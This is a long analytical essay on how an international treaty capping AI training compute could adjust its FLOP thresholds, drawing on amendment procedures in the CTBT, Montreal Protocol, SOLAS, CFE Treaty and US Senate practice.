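Nobody has ever used either CTBT procedure. The treaty allows changes only after it enters into force, which requires ratification by every state listed in its Annex 2, and some have not ratified. A drafter who expects technology to advance during a long wait for ratifications should let the signatories update the thresholds provisionally before the treaty enters into force.

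### Who proposes, and on whose advice

Any party to SOLAS or the CTBT can propose a change, but governments may be slow to do so, as the Novichok case showed. An AI treaty should therefore require its technical body to propose a change when the body's estimate of the compute needed for a feared capability comes close to the treaty's ceiling. Governments might press the experts to keep the estimate just high enough to avoid triggering a proposal. Publishing the estimate and its range of uncertainty every few months would make such pressure easier to notice.

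Under the Montreal Protocol, the parties decide on adjustments "based on the assessments" that they carry out under another article. This ties the vote to evidence, but a late or disputed assessment can delay the decision. Under the CTBT, the Director-General has 60 days to describe the consequences of a proposal. FAS notes that this evaluation is not a formal approval or recommendation, so officials cannot use it to block a proposal.

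The CTBT model suits a compute ceiling better. Estimates of yearly efficiency gains run from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60, so parties to a treaty that required an agreed scientific finding before each vote might never hold a vote. The experts should give a range by a fixed date, and the vote should go ahead even if they disagree.

### Who decides

Under the original Montreal Protocol, an adjustment needed a two-thirds majority that accounted for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. The largest users could therefore block a cut in their own use. The 1990 London Amendment (UNEP text) replaced the consumption condition with a requirement for both a majority of developing countries and a majority of the other parties, so neither group can now impose a limit on the other.

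An AI treaty could use the same idea by requiring a majority of the states that host large AI clusters and a majority of those that do not. Weighting votes by computing capacity would be worse, because states would gain voting power by buying the chips that the treaty is meant to restrain. SOLAS weights governments by merchant tonnage only when counting objections, and governments with half the world's tonnage can block an amendment. In an AI treaty, one or two countries could own half the computing capacity, so an equivalent rule would give them a veto.

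The leading AI powers may refuse to join without a veto. If so, the drafter should check whether each veto applies to raising the ceiling or lowering it, because a veto over raising it protects the other parties, but a veto over lowering it lets one government keep the ceiling where it is while algorithms improve.

### What silence can achieve

IMO adopted tacit acceptance after its older method of amending conventions failed. Under that method, two thirds of the parties had to accept an amendment before it took effect. IMO's *Conventions* explains that this often required more acceptances than the original convention had needed to enter into force. IMO adopted six amendments to the 1960 version of SOLAS between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to take effect. Under tacit acceptance, amendments generally take effect within 18 to 24 months.

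Those early amendments had already passed a vote, so governments had probably neglected them more than opposed them. Tacit acceptance solves the problem of neglect because a government that does nothing no longer delays the others. It helps much less when governments oppose an amendment, as IMO's attempt to put a price on shipping emissions has shown.

According to the National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026), the framework would become a new chapter in an annex to MARPOL, IMO's pollution convention. MARPOL also uses tacit acceptance. Governments approved the draft in April 2025, but in October, after a campaign led by the United States and Saudi Arabia, a simple majority adjourned the session that was supposed to adopt it. Ship & Bunker's *MEPC 84* reports that the following spring, 59 countries supported the framework as the basis for further work and 51 wanted to reopen it.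 Even if all 59 had voted to adopt it, the framework would have fallen short of a two-thirds majority.

In December 2026 governments approved a weaker outline as the basis for further talks. It replaces two schedules of emission cuts with a single schedule that splits at an unspecified later date, and it leaves the targets undecided. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) puts the earliest start for the measures at 2029 instead of 2027. The period in which silence would count as consent has not begun, and Schuler (2026), in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again*, considers adoption of the original package increasingly unlikely.

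An AI treaty could use tacit acceptance for reporting forms, inspection equipment and corrections to the definition of an H100-equivalent. Governments will not overlook a change to the training ceiling, so the majority needed to adopt one matters more than whether silence counts as acceptance.

### Opt-outs and withdrawal

A government that objects to a SOLAS amendment in time does not have to apply it. This works for ships partly because other countries need not recognise the objector's safety certificates on matters the amendment covers, so its ships may have trouble in foreign ports. It also works because an outdated lifeboat mainly endangers the people on the ship that carries it. A government that only needs more time can exempt itself for up to a year, and other countries must then continue to recognise its certificates.

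Opt-outs are poorly suited to weapons limits. If one AI power opts out of a lower training ceiling, the others bear the danger of its larger runs, and they cannot turn its models away as a port can turn away a ship. They would then have good reason to opt out too. Opt-outs therefore suit rules that benefit a state through its own compliance, such as a common format for reports.

According to FAS, the purposes of the CTBT's amendment rule include avoiding a "two-tiered" regime and giving states and their legislatures a chance to block changes. A state can block an amendment for everyone by voting against it, or by voting for it and then not ratifying it. This keeps obligations equal but makes change very difficult. The Montreal adjustment procedure keeps them equal by binding the minority, which is faster but requires states to accept more in advance.

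An outvoted state can still leave the treaty, so the drafter should compare the notice period for withdrawal with the time a change needs to take effect. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a study of how such an agreement might end, a party to the Montreal Protocol must give a year's notice and cannot withdraw in the first four years. An adjustment normally takes effect six months after notification, so it binds a departing state for a while. If the notice period were four months, the state could leave before the new limit applied to it.

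### When the change takes effect

On 7 December 1995 the parties to the Montreal Protocol lowered the limit on HCFCs, a group of chemicals used in refrigeration. They changed a percentage in Article 2F's formula for each country's consumption from "three point one" to "two point eight" (UNEP, *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*). The change took effect for all parties on 5 August 1996 (United Nations, *Adoption of Adjustments*, 1996), eight months later and without ratification.

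About two of those months passed before the United Nations sent the formal notification that started the six-month period. If the period had started on the day of the vote, the change would have applied in June. A two-month delay matters little for refrigerants, but if efficiency improves sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by about a quarter in that time.

The treaty also needs a rule for work that has already begun. Under SOLAS, an amendment on ship structure normally applies only to ships whose keels are laid, or that reach a similar stage, after it takes effect. The same rule for training runs would lead developers to rush to start large runs before the amendment took effect. A better rule would let developers finish only the runs they had reported before the proposal was published, and would set a date by which those runs must end.

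### Limits on the deciding body

Parties to the Montreal Protocol can use its adjustment procedure to change the limits on chemicals already listed, but not to add new ones. The same procedure covers the weights that convert tonnes of different chemicals into a common measure of ozone damage, so the counting rule is as hard to change as the limits.

The CTBT lists the parts that can be changed by a simplified procedure. These parts cover the monitoring stations, the screening of their data and confidence-building measures, and only administrative or technical changes to them qualify. The treaty excludes the rules for on-site inspections, which can change only by full amendment. Listing the provisions prevents many, though not all, arguments about what "technical" means.

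An AI treaty could let its council change the training ceiling and the rule for counting FLOP by the same vote, but require an amendment to ban privately owned graphics cards. If the council could extend its own powers by calling the change technical, states could not know the scope of the treaty they were consenting to.

### Procedure time against threshold life

If efficiency improves by a factor of g a year and changing the threshold takes D years, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g^D while the parties wait. The Montreal row below adds the six months' notice to the timing of the 1995 adjustment. All times start from the formal proposal.

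| Procedure | Time | Efficiency gain at 3× a year | Efficiency gain at 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTBT simplified change, no objection | 360 days | 3 times | 6 times |
| Montreal adjustment | About 14 months | 4 times | 8 times |
| Listing of the Novichok agents | 600 days | 6 times | 19 times |
| SOLAS amendment, shortest period | 24 months | 9 times | 36 times |
| SOLAS amendment, standard period | 36 months | 27 times | 216 times |

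If g is 6, a tenfold safety margin would disappear after about 15 months. If a threshold change were proposed on the day the treaty took effect, a Montreal adjustment could enter into force just in time, but a change under the Novichok procedure would be four months late.

The margin also has to cover the wait before the parties consider a proposal. If they consider proposals only once a year and then need 360 days, nearly two years can pass between a new discovery and a new ceiling. The margin would then have to be about ninefold if g is 3 and 35-fold if g is 6. A slow procedure is tolerable only with a large margin, so drafters can use this calculation to choose between a lower ceiling and a faster procedure.

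Some of the delay is easy to remove. When Russia objected to the Novichok proposal, the matter waited for the next regular Conference. An AI treaty could allow a special session instead. The CTBT lets its Executive Council recommend a waiting period other than 180 days before a change takes effect. If a procedure allowed 30 days for advice, 30 for the decision and 30 for notice, the efficiency gain during that time would be limited to about 1.3 times if g is 3 and 1.6 times if g is 6. Governments with few AI experts would struggle to form a view so quickly, so the treaty should pay for them to get independent advice.

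### Fast tightening and slow loosening

A treaty can set different procedures for lowering and raising a threshold. For example, the deciding body could lower the training ceiling by a two-thirds vote within 90 days, while raising it above its original level would take a full amendment. This lets the parties respond to better algorithms and protects the agreement from lobbying by companies that want larger training runs.

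The CTBT is an extreme case of making a limit slow to loosen. It bans nuclear explosions even for peaceful purposes, but a state can ask a review conference to consider allowing them. The conference would have to agree by consensus, then recommend an amendment that ruled out any military benefit. That amendment would still have to pass the full procedure, where a single "no" vote would defeat it. The Montreal Protocol makes tightening easy, since any party can take stricter measures at home without anyone's approval. Under the IAEA's model safeguards agreement, the Board can raise the exemption limits but cannot lower them. This makes loosening easier than tightening, which is the wrong way round for an AI ceiling.

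States can get around an asymmetric rule by pairing a lower ceiling with a looser way of counting FLOP. The treaty should therefore classify each change by its effect. Any change that would make a previously forbidden run or chip stock lawful should need the slower procedure, and so should any package that contains such a change.

Making a limit easier to lower than to raise can also discourage tightening. A government that knows it may never get a limit raised again has a reason to vote against lowering it, even if it thinks the danger is probably real. One answer is to let each tightening lapse after two years unless the parties confirm it. That makes a "yes" vote less risky, but a minority large enough to block confirmation could then restore the old limit by waiting. Confirmation should therefore need a smaller majority than the original decision.

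### Floors and ceilings in the articles

An article could allow the council to set the training limit between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. States would then know that the council cannot abandon the ban by raising the limit too far, and universities and small companies would know that it cannot forbid ordinary research by lowering it too far.

A range delays obsolescence but does not prevent it. If the council started at 10^24 and lowered the limit as efficiency improved, it would reach the lower bound within a few years. Lowering the limit further would then require an amendment, which a single large state might block. A council under pressure from industry could also keep the limit at the upper bound throughout without breaking any rule. The article could require the council to publish a reason each year it leaves the limit unchanged, which would at least give the other parties something to challenge.

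### Emergency changes

Some changes can't wait even 90 days. The MIRI draft lets the head of its technical body change the FLOP thresholds for 30 days in an emergency. The short limit keeps one official from rewriting the treaty, but the emergency change will expire too soon if the ordinary procedure takes longer than 30 days. If a 360-day procedure started on the same day as the emergency change, the old threshold would return for 11 months while the danger remained.

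The treaty should require the council to meet within the emergency period and vote on whether to keep the change until the ordinary procedure ends. It also has to deal with misuse. An official could renew an emergency measure every month on the same evidence, which a ban on renewal without new evidence would help prevent. An official could also announce a measure just before a rival's training run was due to finish. In that case, the affected developer could pause the run and save its progress, so that a mistaken order would delay the run but not force the developer to start again.

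### Scheduled reviews

A review date forces the parties to reconsider a threshold even if no government wants to raise the subject. The CTBT schedules its first review ten years after entry into force, and the review must take new science and technology into account. Ten years is too long for a ceiling on training compute, which needs a review at least every year. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of 3 each year (g = 3), it would fall by a factor of about 59,000 in ten years.

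Parties can easily skip a review or end it without a result. Under the CTBT, a majority of parties can decide not to hold the first review, and later ones take place only if the Conference decides to call them. Delegates can also meet, disagree and leave the threshold unchanged, or use it as leverage in an unrelated trade dispute. An AI treaty could reduce this risk by requiring a vote on the technical body's proposed figure at every review and giving parties no power to postpone the vote.

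The parties to the Montreal Protocol have had better results, agreeing on adjustments at seven of their meetings, from the second to the thirtieth, as UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* shows. They were less satisfied with amendments, and in 1990 they recommended reviewing the parent convention's rules to speed up changes to its protocols, according to UNEP's *Decision II/16*.

### Formulas and schedules

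A formula can lower the ceiling without a vote. The simplest version is

T(t) = T0 / r^t,

where T0 is the starting ceiling, t is the time in years and r is a reduction factor fixed in the treaty. With T0 at 10^24 FLOP and r at 3, the ceiling would fall to about 3.3 × 10^23 after one year and 3.7 × 10^22 after three. If efficiency actually rose sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 216 in three years and the ceiling by a factor of 27. The ceiling would still have weakened, but by a factor of 8 instead of 216. The parties would only have to vote to depart from the schedule, so a deadlock would leave the limit falling instead of standing still.

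The drafter could also let the technical body measure g and use the result in place of r. That would follow the technology more closely, but the parties would then argue about the measurement instead. Developers could keep their best methods secret to make progress look slow, and a government that wanted to halt a rival could fund research that made progress look fast. The measure might also fail once AI systems reached the maximum scores on its benchmarks. Since the estimates differ so widely and have a high rate of false alarms, a fixed r is safer, with a vote to correct it if the evidence becomes clear.

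Automatic loosening, as in the escalator clause of the 1936 naval treaty, deserves much more suspicion. A party that wanted larger training runs would have a reason to ignore it when a country outside the treaty exceeded the ceiling.

### Sunset dates

A sunset date ends a limit unless the parties renew it. Governments may accept a strict limit more readily if they know it will expire, but a state that wants it to end then only has to refuse renewal. Companies can also collect data and build data centres in advance, so they can start huge training runs the day after the limit expires.

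The effect of a sunset clause depends on which rule applies once the provision expires. If a temporary increase in the ceiling expires, the stricter limit returns, and states that want larger runs need enough votes to renew the increase. Sunset clauses are therefore much safer for exemptions and increases than for the ban itself.

### Finke's conditions for raising the limit

Finke asks when an agreement should allow larger training runs. He assumes a cap on training compute like the one in the MIRI draft, with China and the members of NATO as parties. In this scenario, other countries could still develop advanced AI, though with much less capacity, and no party can remotely switch off another's chips. He surveyed agreements on arms, climate and the ozone layer and found none that set conditions for ending because it had achieved its purpose.

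He judges possible conditions by four criteria, here in his order of importance:

- Accuracy: the condition is met only if the risk has really fallen, even when companies work to satisfy it on paper or opponents of AI work to keep the limit in place.
- Preservation of sovereignty: each state keeps a plausible way out if its view of the risks changes.
- Verifiability: all parties can tell whether the condition has been met.
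- Precedent: similar conditions have worked in earlier agreements.

The order depends on his assumption that governments will fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and will also expect large economic benefits from it. If they feared it less, he would give the last three criteria more weight. His grades for each type of condition follow.

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
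|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition at all | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions specified later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

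Progress in safety gets the best grade for accuracy, but it is hard to turn into a test. Finke describes a defence against misuse that testers spent about 3,000 hours in total trying to break, without any of them getting harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. Raising a treaty's ceiling after the first result would have meant relying on a false assurance. A council of experts could judge the evidence as a whole, but governments might not share its view of which risks matter or how much risk is tolerable.

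His medium grade for the accuracy of an incident test seems too high, because he points out that someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause incidents on purpose. He also doubts that a period without incidents under the limit would show that development without it was safe. This seems the stronger objection, because the models that worry governments most would not yet exist. Tying the limit to a global project has another weakness, because if the limit can rise only after a particular state joins, that state can keep it in force by staying out.

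Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which the parties set up an organisation to propose conditions for raising the limit. These conditions would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. The parties themselves must agree to the conditions. If they can't, they may agree to extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. A state may withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice. Finke bases this notice period on the shortest time taken to build a frontier data centre so far. He would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of catching up.

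Postponing the conditions follows the ozone agreements, in which states first committed to research and wrote binding limits two years later. But in Finke's proposal the limit applies from the start, and only the conditions for ending it are left for later. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, favour a similar mixture for a general AI convention, with a wide scope and specific obligations where states already agree. They warn that a convention without strong obligations could be ineffective, as many have been before.

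The default in Finke's plan is a serious weakness because extending the limit requires agreement. A state that wants the limit to end can reject every proposed condition for five years and then refuse to extend it. Finke suggests that the consent of a chosen group of parties could be enough to move to the next phase. This would prevent a minor party from blocking the conditions, but a member of the group could still do so.

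A fixed cap would also weaken a great deal in five years, because the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 243 if g is 3 and almost 7,800 if g is 6. Finke accepts that AI would keep improving under the cap, but his plan has no procedure for lowering it. A drafter could add one, and could reverse the default so that the existing ceiling stays in force until the parties agree on conditions for raising it. A government that found this intolerable could still withdraw, but it would have to do so openly and give its reasons, instead of waiting for the agreement to expire.

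## Getting later changes approved by national legislatures

A treaty council can lower the training ceiling without changing what any company may lawfully do, because a treaty binds states and a company's duties usually come from national law. Suppose the council lowers the ceiling from 10^24 to 3 × 10^23 FLOP, but an American statute still contains the old figure. A developer could lawfully finish a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP and put the United States in breach of the treaty. Article 27 of the Vienna Convention bars a state from using its own law to justify failing to perform a treaty.

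Nuclear arms treaties mostly avoided this problem because they limited weapons that governments own. The U.S. Senate's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010) records the State Department's advice that New START would need no implementing legislation. An AI treaty would limit private companies, so it would need national laws from the start, and those laws would have to keep up with changes to the treaty's thresholds.

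### Which changes have gone to the US Senate

The US Constitution requires two thirds of the senators present to consent to a treaty but does not specify who must approve a later change. The Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* also describes agreements that the president makes alone and agreements that both houses of Congress approve through ordinary legislation. Presidents and senators have argued about which route a change to a treaty requires.

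| Change | Approval in the United States |
|---|---|
| Cut in defended areas under the ABM Treaty, 1974 | Senate consent |
| Technical changes to the INF protocols, from 1988 | None, because the treaty did not count them as amendments |
| Redrawn zone under the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, 1996 | Senate consent, after the president had first sought a vote of both houses |
| New START inspection and data rules, 2012 to 2017 | None, because the treaty's commission could agree on them |
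| New chemicals in Schedule 1, 2019 | No new Senate vote, because the treaty had a simplified procedure |
| Five-year extension of New START, 2021 | None, because the treaty text allowed it |

Changes to inspection methods have generally been made without a Senate vote, while changes to the forces a country may have or deploy have gone to the Senate. The chemical additions restricted new substances without a Senate vote, but the Senate had already approved the procedure for adding them.

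The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 requires the secretary of state to send Congress the texts of agreements that bypass the Senate. A 2022 amendment requires the secretary to report the legal authority for each one too, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). This reporting helps Congress supervise the president but does not give it a vote. A majority decision by an AI council might not count as an agreement under the Act, so Congress should require separate reports on such decisions.

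### A new map for the old limits

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in 1990, limited the tanks, artillery and other heavy equipment of NATO and the Warsaw Pact. Article V set further limits for a "flank zone" that included the North Caucasus. From 1993 Russia argued that these limits allowed it too few forces there, and Ukraine also objected to them. In May 1996 the 30 parties adopted the Flank Document, which kept the figures in Article V but removed some Russian and Ukrainian territory from the zone.

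The flank agreement to the CFE Treaty kept the same numerical limits on Russian equipment but applied them to less territory, so Russia could keep more equipment in the original zone. The State Department told senators that the limits had not changed, according to the U.S. Senate's *Flank Document Agreement to the CFE Treaty* (1997). Walkling reported "new, higher limits" in *CFE 'Flank' Accord Enters into Force; Senate Warns Russia on Deployments*. A council could loosen an AI treaty in the same way by leaving the ceiling at 10^24 FLOP and counting fewer operations toward it.

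The negotiators had deliberately left the map out of the treaty in 1990, and President Bush had not formally submitted it to the Senate. The Clinton administration's lawyers therefore concluded that redrawing the map was not an amendment. But redrawing it changed an understanding the Senate had relied on when it approved the treaty. The condition named after Joseph Biden and Robert Byrd, which senators had attached to the INF Treaty in 1988, required Senate consent or a statute for such a change. In August 1996 the administration asked for a statute, which needed only simple majorities in both houses.

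The Justice Department's *Validity of Congressional-Executive Agreements that Substantially Modify the United States' Obligations* (1996) argued that the president, acting with the authority of Congress, can consent to treaty changes for the United States without a separate Senate vote. It reasoned that a later statute can override a treaty within American law, and that the parties can change their international obligations by consent.

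According to the Congressional Record (1997), Biden told the Senate that he and Byrd had never thought simple majorities could approve a treaty amendment. Long-standing court decisions supported the first step of the Justice Department's argument. The last step was more doubtful, because it would let a president obtain a treaty with a two-thirds vote and then substantially change it with a smaller majority.

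Clinton avoided a test of the question by sending the Flank Document to the Senate on 7 April 1997 as an "accommodation to the desires of the Senate", without conceding that he had to. All 100 senators approved it on 14 May, as Voteview's *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 67* (1997) shows, and it entered into force the next day.

The unanimous vote followed a hurried review. The parties had set a deadline of 15 May, and the Senate allowed 90 minutes for debate. Byrd said he had learned only that afternoon of a classified American statement to Russia related to the agreement. Biden, who supported the document, agreed that senators should not handle major security questions in such a rush. If an AI council changed its ceiling every year, legislatures could face the same pressure each time.

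The parties handled the wait for approval well. From 31 May 1996 they provisionally applied the extra inspections and Russia's commitment not to increase its equipment in the original flank zone. The new map, which loosened the limits, could not take effect until every party had approved it.

### The conditions the Senate attached

The Foreign Relations Committee recommended 14 conditions, which the Congressional Record (1997) reproduces. Several concerned later changes:

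- The president had to resubmit the whole Flank Document, together with any change to it, unless the change was solely "of a minor administrative or technical nature".
- The same test applied to any new boundary for the flank zone.
- The president could not treat the 1988 condition as permission to approve treaty amendments by simple majorities in both houses.
- Before accepting any change to the rules on storage sites, the president had to report on its military effects. The Senate found that removing those rules could bring up to 7,000 more tanks into active units.

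The storage-site condition is the best model for a technical threshold. It names a rule, explains why the rule matters and requires the analysis before the government agrees to a change. The word "minor" is much less useful because the resolution does not define it, so a president could call a small boundary change minor even if it put an armoured division outside the zone.

Sending the whole document back to the Senate is also risky, because senators could reopen parts that nobody had proposed to change. In 1991, Graham and Ifft expected that the parties to START could later lower its numerical limits without renegotiating its inspection procedures. An AI treaty could likewise put only the new number and its supporting evidence to a vote.

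Clinton objected to seven of the conditions, including the two on later changes to the document and to the zone's boundary. According to the White House, he argued that a resolution could not alter the constitutional division of powers but promised to carry out the conditions anyway. One condition required him to submit to the Senate any agreement that added countries to the ABM Treaty, a decision he considered the president's alone. Trent Lott, the Senate majority leader, had warned that new parties could block future American amendments. An AI treaty raises the same concern, because a change in the council's membership could affect every later vote on the ceiling.

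### New START and the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Senate approved New START's articles, Protocol and annexes together (Congressional Record, 2010), and so accepted the Bilateral Consultative Commission's power to make technical changes to the Protocol. But many senators feared that the commission might restrict American missile defences. The Senate's resolution recorded an understanding that any new limit on deploying missile defences would need an amendment and Senate consent, even if the commission had agreed to it (Lawfare's *New START, Missile Defense, Treaty Amendments*). The president also had to consult leading senators before the commission considered additional measures.

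The Senate had been less strict about the Moscow Treaty of 2002, an earlier US–Russian agreement on nuclear reductions. In the resolution text reproduced by the Arms Control Association, the Senate only "expects" consultation before meetings of the treaty's commission. This leaves more to the president's goodwill than a condition would.

The Senate's 1997 resolution on the Chemical Weapons Convention treats amendments differently from additions to the chemical lists. It requires the president to submit every adopted amendment to the Senate as a treaty. It also requires an American representative to attend and vote at every Amendment Conference, where a single "no" vote defeats an amendment. For a proposed addition to the lists, the president must notify the Foreign Relations Committee, report on the likely effects and consult it on whether to object. Senators can therefore influence the decision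 while the United States can still object, but the Senate does not have to vote on each addition.

### When only the interpretation changes

A government can also alter a limit by reinterpreting it. In the 1980s the Reagan administration claimed that the ABM Treaty allowed more testing of missile defences than the Senate had understood when it approved the treaty. *Constitutional Bait and Switch* (Koplow, 1989) argues that once the president and Senate have jointly settled a treaty's meaning, neither can change it alone. Koplow would consider what officials told senators, how far the new reading departs from the old one, and whether it adds or removes obligations.

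Senators' questions about definitions can therefore have lasting effects. If an administration tells the Senate that an AI treaty counts the operations used to train a teacher model, a later president should not be able to exclude them by issuing new guidance. But Koplow concedes that it can be hard to tell whether an interpretation has been settled. So senators should put the important counting rules in the resolution instead of relying on testimony.

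### The 2019 chemical changes in national law

The additions to Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect on 7 June 2020, and Article XV makes such changes binding on all parties on the same date. The Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023) nevertheless gives 5 February 2021, 243 days later, as the date they entered into force for Canada. Canada was one of the three countries that proposed the first additions, so the delay probably reflects domestic steps rather than opposition.

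The title of the Canadian publication calls the changes "amendments", although the parties adopted them through the simplified procedure. National law may label a change differently from the treaty, so drafters cannot rely on the treaty's label to avoid a vote in the national legislature.

The US Commerce Department's regulations contain their own versions of the chemical schedules, so the department has to issue a rule before companies must report on a chemical newly added to the treaty's schedules. The rule doesn't need a Senate vote, but officials still have to write it, make it consistent with existing law and give companies time to comply. A statute can also prevent them from following the treaty closely, as a 1998 law did with the low-concentration limit for Schedule 2A chemicals.

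Such delays would be too long for an AI treaty. The Canadian date came 843 days after the first proposal. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of more than 60 in that time, compared with a factor of 19 by the date the change took effect internationally.

### Approval in the United Kingdom and China

In the United Kingdom, the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 normally requires the government to lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it. The House of Commons can block ratification for as long as it keeps passing resolutions against it. The House of Lords can only make the government explain why it wants to proceed. The Act does not cover decisions made under a treaty unless they amend or replace part of the treaty. The procedure also does not apply to amendments that take effect without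 ratification or a similar formal step, as under tacit acceptance.

Treaties do not change British law by themselves. To apply a lower ceiling to companies, ministers would need a new Act or a power to make regulations under an existing one. Parliament could therefore have little say over the international change but control its effect in British law. If Parliament rejected the regulations, the lower ceiling would still bind the United Kingdom internationally.

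China's constitution gives the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress the power to ratify treaties and "important agreements". Under a 1990 law, the State Council, the country's cabinet, approves some other agreements. Amendments broadly follow the same procedure as the original agreement. A ban on large training runs would almost certainly go to the Standing Committee. A decision by the treaty's council, within limits the committee had already approved, could more plausibly count as carrying out the treaty, though officials might still need to change domestic rules.

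The Standing Committee normally meets about every two months and rarely opposes the leadership, so it is less likely than the US Senate to delay a change. Persuading the government to accept the change in the treaty council would be harder than getting the committee's approval.

### The case against letting a council bind companies

Foreign officials may outlaw the main use of a data centre after a company has spent billions of dollars on it. The company can't vote those officials out and may have had no chance to present evidence to them. Loosening a limit also raises a democratic problem, because it exposes the public to more danger without the approval of its representatives.

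American courts share some of this concern. In 2006 a federal appeals court refused to enforce a decision that the parties to the Montreal Protocol had made about exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide. An environmental group had argued that the decision required stricter American rules. The court treated the decision as a political commitment, partly because giving an international body the power to make domestic law would raise serious constitutional questions. A court could also refuse to enforce an AI council's decision to lower a ceiling if the treaty were the decision's only legal basis in American law.

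The usual solution is for the legislature to set bounds in advance. If Congress approves a law that allows a ceiling from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, it has consented to every value in between. This answers much of the democratic objection, provided the range is narrow enough to limit the council and for legislators to understand what they are accepting.

A notice period gives companies time to adjust and governments time to write rules. But Canada's date came 423 days after the OPCW notified the parties, far more than the 180 days in the treaty. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, a notice period that long would allow roughly an eightfold gain. It is better to require national authorities to prepare the necessary powers before the treaty takes effect.

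A national veto gives stronger protection, but it helps a legislature only if the legislature controls how its government votes. Otherwise, a president may accept changes that the legislature dislikes. A veto also lets one country keep an outdated ceiling in place for all the others.

Legislative review after the council's decision is less obstructive. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union can each stop a change to the AI Act's threshold by objecting before the deadline. The US Congress could not copy this directly, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can overturn executive decisions only by passing a measure that the president can veto. Congress could instead require a fast vote before a large change takes effect, or pass a joint resolution to overturn a national rule. Overturning the rule would protect companies at home but leave the country in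 breach of the treaty, so any review should end before the government loses its right to object.

### Wording that sends large changes back

The national law can refer to the ceiling in three ways:

| Wording of the law | What happens when the council lowers the ceiling | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| "10^24 FLOP" | The legislature must pass a new law | Breach of the treaty if it is late |
| "The ceiling in force under the treaty" | The new limit applies automatically | A constitutional challenge |
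| "A ceiling set by the national regulator between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP" | The regulator issues a rule | Delay or refusal by the regulator |

The third version is the safest choice for the United States, because an American official makes the binding decision under a power Congress has granted. The law should require the regulator to adopt the council's figure within a fixed period and allow a temporary order while the regulator prepares the full rule.

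The treaty could say:

> "The council may set the ceiling between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Any decision that permits a run above 10^24 FLOP, measured by the counting rules in force at ratification, is an amendment."

The second sentence prevents the council from using a new counting rule to exceed the range. For example, counting each 16-bit operation as half would require an amendment even if the written ceiling stayed at 10^24 FLOP. The treaty should also require an amendment before the council can ban runs below 10^22 FLOP, as measured by the original counting rule.

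The Senate's resolution of consent could then say:

> "The president may accept a ceiling within this range without further Senate consent. The United States shall vote against any ceiling outside this range, and any change to the council's voting rules, until the Senate has consented to it."

A Senate condition binds only the American government, so the resolution of ratification has to control how the United States votes on later changes to the treaty. If the treaty let other countries adopt a change over an American objection, requiring the United States to vote "no" would not be enough. The treaty itself must therefore classify changes that need legislative approval as amendments that each state has to ratify.

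For a change outside the range, the US Senate would have to consent to the treaty amendment, and both houses of Congress would have to pass a new statute widening the regulator's power. Congress could set a deadline for both votes, with the council's analysis due well before it. If the change would lower the ceiling below the range, the treaty could freeze new runs above the proposed level while legislatures decide. The Flank Document is a precedent for this, but the freeze would need its own time limit and a basis in national law, because it would stop private projects before any legislature had approved the new ceiling.

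## Placing the numbers in an AI agreement: a worked example

As of late 2026, no international agreement in force limits the compute that anyone may use to train an AI model. The commitments made so far are voluntary, and the two described here don't cap training either. According to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, a French-led declaration promises more information sharing and early warnings of serious incidents. Its supporters include Canada, Japan, Norway and several large AI companies. The accord that six American technology companies signed at the White House is less than 400 words long and has no legal force, according to CNA's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?*.

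A binding limit looks unlikely soon. In September 2026 President Trump rejected a slowdown because he wanted the United States to stay ahead of China, while Xi Jinping promoted a Chinese-led network for open-source AI. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for the industry to pace itself but concedes that a verifiable limit between the two countries may be unachievable. Scher and colleagues also say that the political will for their draft agreement does not exist yet, but they want a text ready in case that changes.

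### What the proposals limit

The published proposals differ widely. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) would cap training at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the ceiling in the MIRI draft. That gap equals about six years of progress if algorithmic efficiency rises threefold a year, or about four years if it rises sixfold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on controlling the chips. The controls in the last two rows come from Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight proposals.

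| Proposal | Main limits and controls | Where the numbers are |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | No training above 10^24 FLOP; approval needed above 10^22; large chip clusters in monitored facilities | In the articles, but a technical body may change them |
| *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* | No AI development above an "agreed-upon" compute threshold | Left for the parties to agree |
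| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP/s for running a model; approval before training; remote shutdown of chips | In a policy proposal, not a treaty text |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Licences built into chip software; caps on chip production; export controls | In a policy proposal, not a treaty text |

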